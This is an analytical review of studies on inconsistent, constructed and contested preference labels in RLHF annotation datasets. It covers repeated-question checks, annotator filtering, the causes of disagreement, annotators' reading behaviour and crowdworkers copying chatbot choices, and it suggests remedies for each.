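Survey researchers have studied unstable answers since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to political questions bore little relation to their earlier answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to annotators. They place answers on a scale from non-attitudes, which contain no information about what the annotator values, through preferences constructed on the spot, to genuine preferences. They treat measurement failures as a separate category.

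To find out where an answer belongs, a project can repeat the question later, reword it, swap the order of the responses or ask about related items. Ghafouri and colleagues had to make do with existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified each case by hand:

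| Type | What happened | Suggested remedy | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but had to answer | Exclude the answer or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | She formed a view from whatever stood out at the time | Ask a better question | 14 |
| Measurement failure | She misunderstood the task or didn't read the response | Fix the form or screen annotators | 4 |
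| Genuine preference | She had a real view that hadn't settled | Keep the answer | 1 |

The counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They classified a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a reason to care about the content, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges went into that category. An annotator who moved the slider without looking would have produced the same ratings. In one of the factual cases, an annotator rated an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache (a container that people hide for others to find) 89 the first time and 15 the second. She may have had no preference, or she may have been careless the second time. The two explanations call for different remedies, and the ratings don't show which is right.

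Ghafouri and colleagues may also overstate how common inconsistency is. They report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. But only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs of ratings they examined closely involved the same response. In the others, the annotator may have given different scores because one response was better.

One test of the effect of wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. An annotator's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

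PluriHarms annotators never rated an identical prompt twice, so it's hard to know how much of this came from the wording. One reactor prompt averaged 79.6 and the other 64.7, so the wording probably did matter, although some annotators may have thought the requests differed in substance. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3), so ordinary instability in individual ratings could explain the gaps. A project could separate the two effects by repeating some prompts word for word and rewording others.

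### Removing inconsistent annotators

The paper's most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. "Inconsistent" here doesn't mean that annotators changed their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

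inconsistency = variance of her ratings within a theme / variance expected from random sets of her ratings

A value near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across all prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who rates five privacy prompts 20, 30, 60, 80 and 90 may be judging each one carefully, while someone who gives them all 90 may only be reacting to the topic, yet the second annotator gets the better score. The same paper's test of wording includes pairs on one theme in which a careful annotator should rate one prompt as more harmful, so its authors evidently expect some variation within a theme.

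Annotators in the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated votes by panels of five. Panels from the consistent half reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. Removing either half therefore changes many verdicts, probably because many prompts were close to the dividing line. The researchers don't report results for a randomly chosen half, which would have been a useful control.

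These results show that the choice of annotators can change what is labeled harmful in a dataset, but not that the stricter half was right. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this filter improves a reward model. Removing annotators on this basis would be unwise without first checking them against trusted answers or repeated questions.

### A poor annotator or a poor question

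Ghafouri and colleagues also found that differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in their measure of inconsistency, and lasting differences between annotators for only about 11%. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost nothing, and there was no separate cluster of bad annotators. This suggests that stricter recruitment would help little and that the questions deserve more attention. Similarly, differences in strictness explained very little of the disagreement among physicians in HealthBench.

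The evidence isn't conclusive, because some themes may contain a wider range of prompts, which would raise the measure for everyone. When Chew and colleagues used a stricter test, in which annotators rejected their own earlier labels, differences between annotators mattered more than ambiguity in the items. Projects may need to check for both.

Suppose ten annotators each judge the same 20 pairs twice, a week apart. If seven of them change their answers on one pair, that pair is probably too close or too vague to label. If one annotator changes eight of her 20 answers while the others change about two each, her work is probably the problem. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* couldn't make this comparison because each participant judged responses to different questions.

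Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 labels would spend another $250 on repeats. They suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, but that is too few for decisions about individuals. If an annotator repeats 85% of her answers, 20 items give a standard error of about eight percentage points. The $250 in their example buys 100 repeats for each of five annotators, which reduces the standard error to under four points.

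### Causes of disagreement

Repeated questions show that an answer is unstable but not what made the question hard. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. The last column lists changes that each cause would support:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
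| Length | 38% | 44% | A rule on length, or a separate verbosity score |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A rule on lists and headings |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% | Add context, or record how the annotator read it |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Keep every vote |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Say who the user is |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | A written safety policy |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% | A rule on how to refuse |
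| Choice between answering and refusing | 5% | 4% | A rule on when to refuse |
| The model's abilities | 4% | 4% | Say what the assistant can do |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Fact-checking, or expert annotators |

One HelpSteer2 prompt tells the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. An annotator's choice depends on what she thinks the user meant, so hiring a database expert wouldn't necessarily resolve a disagreement. In 2020, OpenAI's annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean. Similar notes here would show that two annotators had interpreted the prompt differently.

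Factual errors were a possible cause of disagreement in only 14% to 24% of the contested pairs, but expert annotators could also help with pairs outside this sample. A pair counts as contested only if people disagreed about it, so the sample leaves out pairs where every annotator believed the same false claim.

The percentages are rough. The researchers developed the categories from 100 examples per dataset, but when three of them coded 50 new examples from each, they often applied the categories differently, with a kappa just under 0.6. The share of contested pairs also depends on how "contested" is defined. The researchers' definition covered 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, but annotators had strong preferences in both directions on only 11% and 15%.

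Underspecified requests are the strongest reason to change the protocol. Extra context, or a note on how the annotator read the request, gives the project new information, while rules on length or format only settle matters of taste.

### What annotators read

Some labels are wrong because the annotator missed part of the text. To study this, de Langis and colleagues recorded how their 300 participants read the HH-RLHF pairs, and published the results as a dataset called PreferRead. Their interface blurred the text except for a small area around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's position showed roughly which words a participant was reading. Earlier research had found that this method gives results similar to eye tracking, which requires special equipment.

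Participants often stopped reading before the end of a response. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. Stopping early makes sense if the response is obviously bad from the start. But an annotator who does so will miss a false claim in the last paragraph, and may reject a response that begins badly and ends with the right answer.

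Participants reread text in 54% of the judgments. They returned to the chosen response in 38.4% of cases and to the rejected one in 25.4%, so they may have been confirming a decision more often than questioning it. Annotators who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed switched more often between the two responses and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315).

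The difficulty of the pairs could explain some of these correlations. People probably go back and forth because the responses are close, and close pairs produce disagreement however carefully people read them. Participants read almost the same share of the words whether they agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%). The mouse interface may also have affected the results, since revealing text takes effort and some participants complained that it slowed them down.

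De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of each response. Their data don't show that this would increase agreement, and they had no trusted answers to measure accuracy against. An easier first step would be to write gold questions in which the decisive error comes at the end. If annotators fail these more often than gold questions with an early error, skipping the ends of responses is a problem for the project. The findings on speed also suggest caution with time limits. A minimum time can catch people who didn't read the responses, but an annotator who takes longer than average may just have a difficult pair.

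### Annotators who use language models

An annotator can also avoid reading by asking a chatbot to choose. Most research on this covers tasks in which people write text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30% to 40% of crowd annotators used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used one for open-ended questions.

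In their own survey of researchers, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds had noticed people using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, so less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. These percentages count researchers who noticed the problem, not annotators who used a model, so they don't show whether the practice has become more common since 2023. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

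None of these figures measures how often annotators use language models for preference labels. The rate could be lower, since clicking on a response is less work than writing a paragraph. It could be higher for long technical responses, which take much longer to read than to paste into a chatbot. Such use would also be harder to detect, because the researchers in the survey relied mostly on writing style and unusually fast answers, and a preference label contains no writing to examine.

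The usual measures of quality may improve when annotators copy a chatbot's choices. Suppose any two annotators agree on 62% of comparisons, and each agrees with a popular chatbot at the same rate. If 30% of annotators start copying the chatbot, 9% of annotator pairs will consist of two copiers. If these pairs agree 95% of the time, overall agreement rises from 62% to about 65%, although nobody is judging better. Test-retest consistency may also rise, and methods that give more weight to annotators who agree with others may favor those who copy.

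*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses a measure that could help detect annotators who copy a language model's labels. It calculates how much two sets of labels have in common beyond what the model's labels already predict. Someone who copies that model will have nothing further in common with the other annotators. However, an honest annotator who happens to agree with the model will look the same, and someone who copies a different model may go undetected. The measure also requires several labels on the same pairs.

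Written reasons are now weaker evidence that an annotator was careful than they were when NVIDIA began collecting them, because a chatbot can supply a plausible reason for either choice. Of the 31 researchers in the survey who noticed language-model use and had taken precautions, about two thirds had warned people against it and a third had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning can give people the idea of using a model, and that determined annotators can get around technical barriers. Guidelines should at least say which uses are allowed, since Skywork's annotators improved their labels with search engines and language models under clear rules. A project can also include gold questions that popular chatbots get wrong but a careful reader gets right, though it will have to replace them as the chatbots improve.
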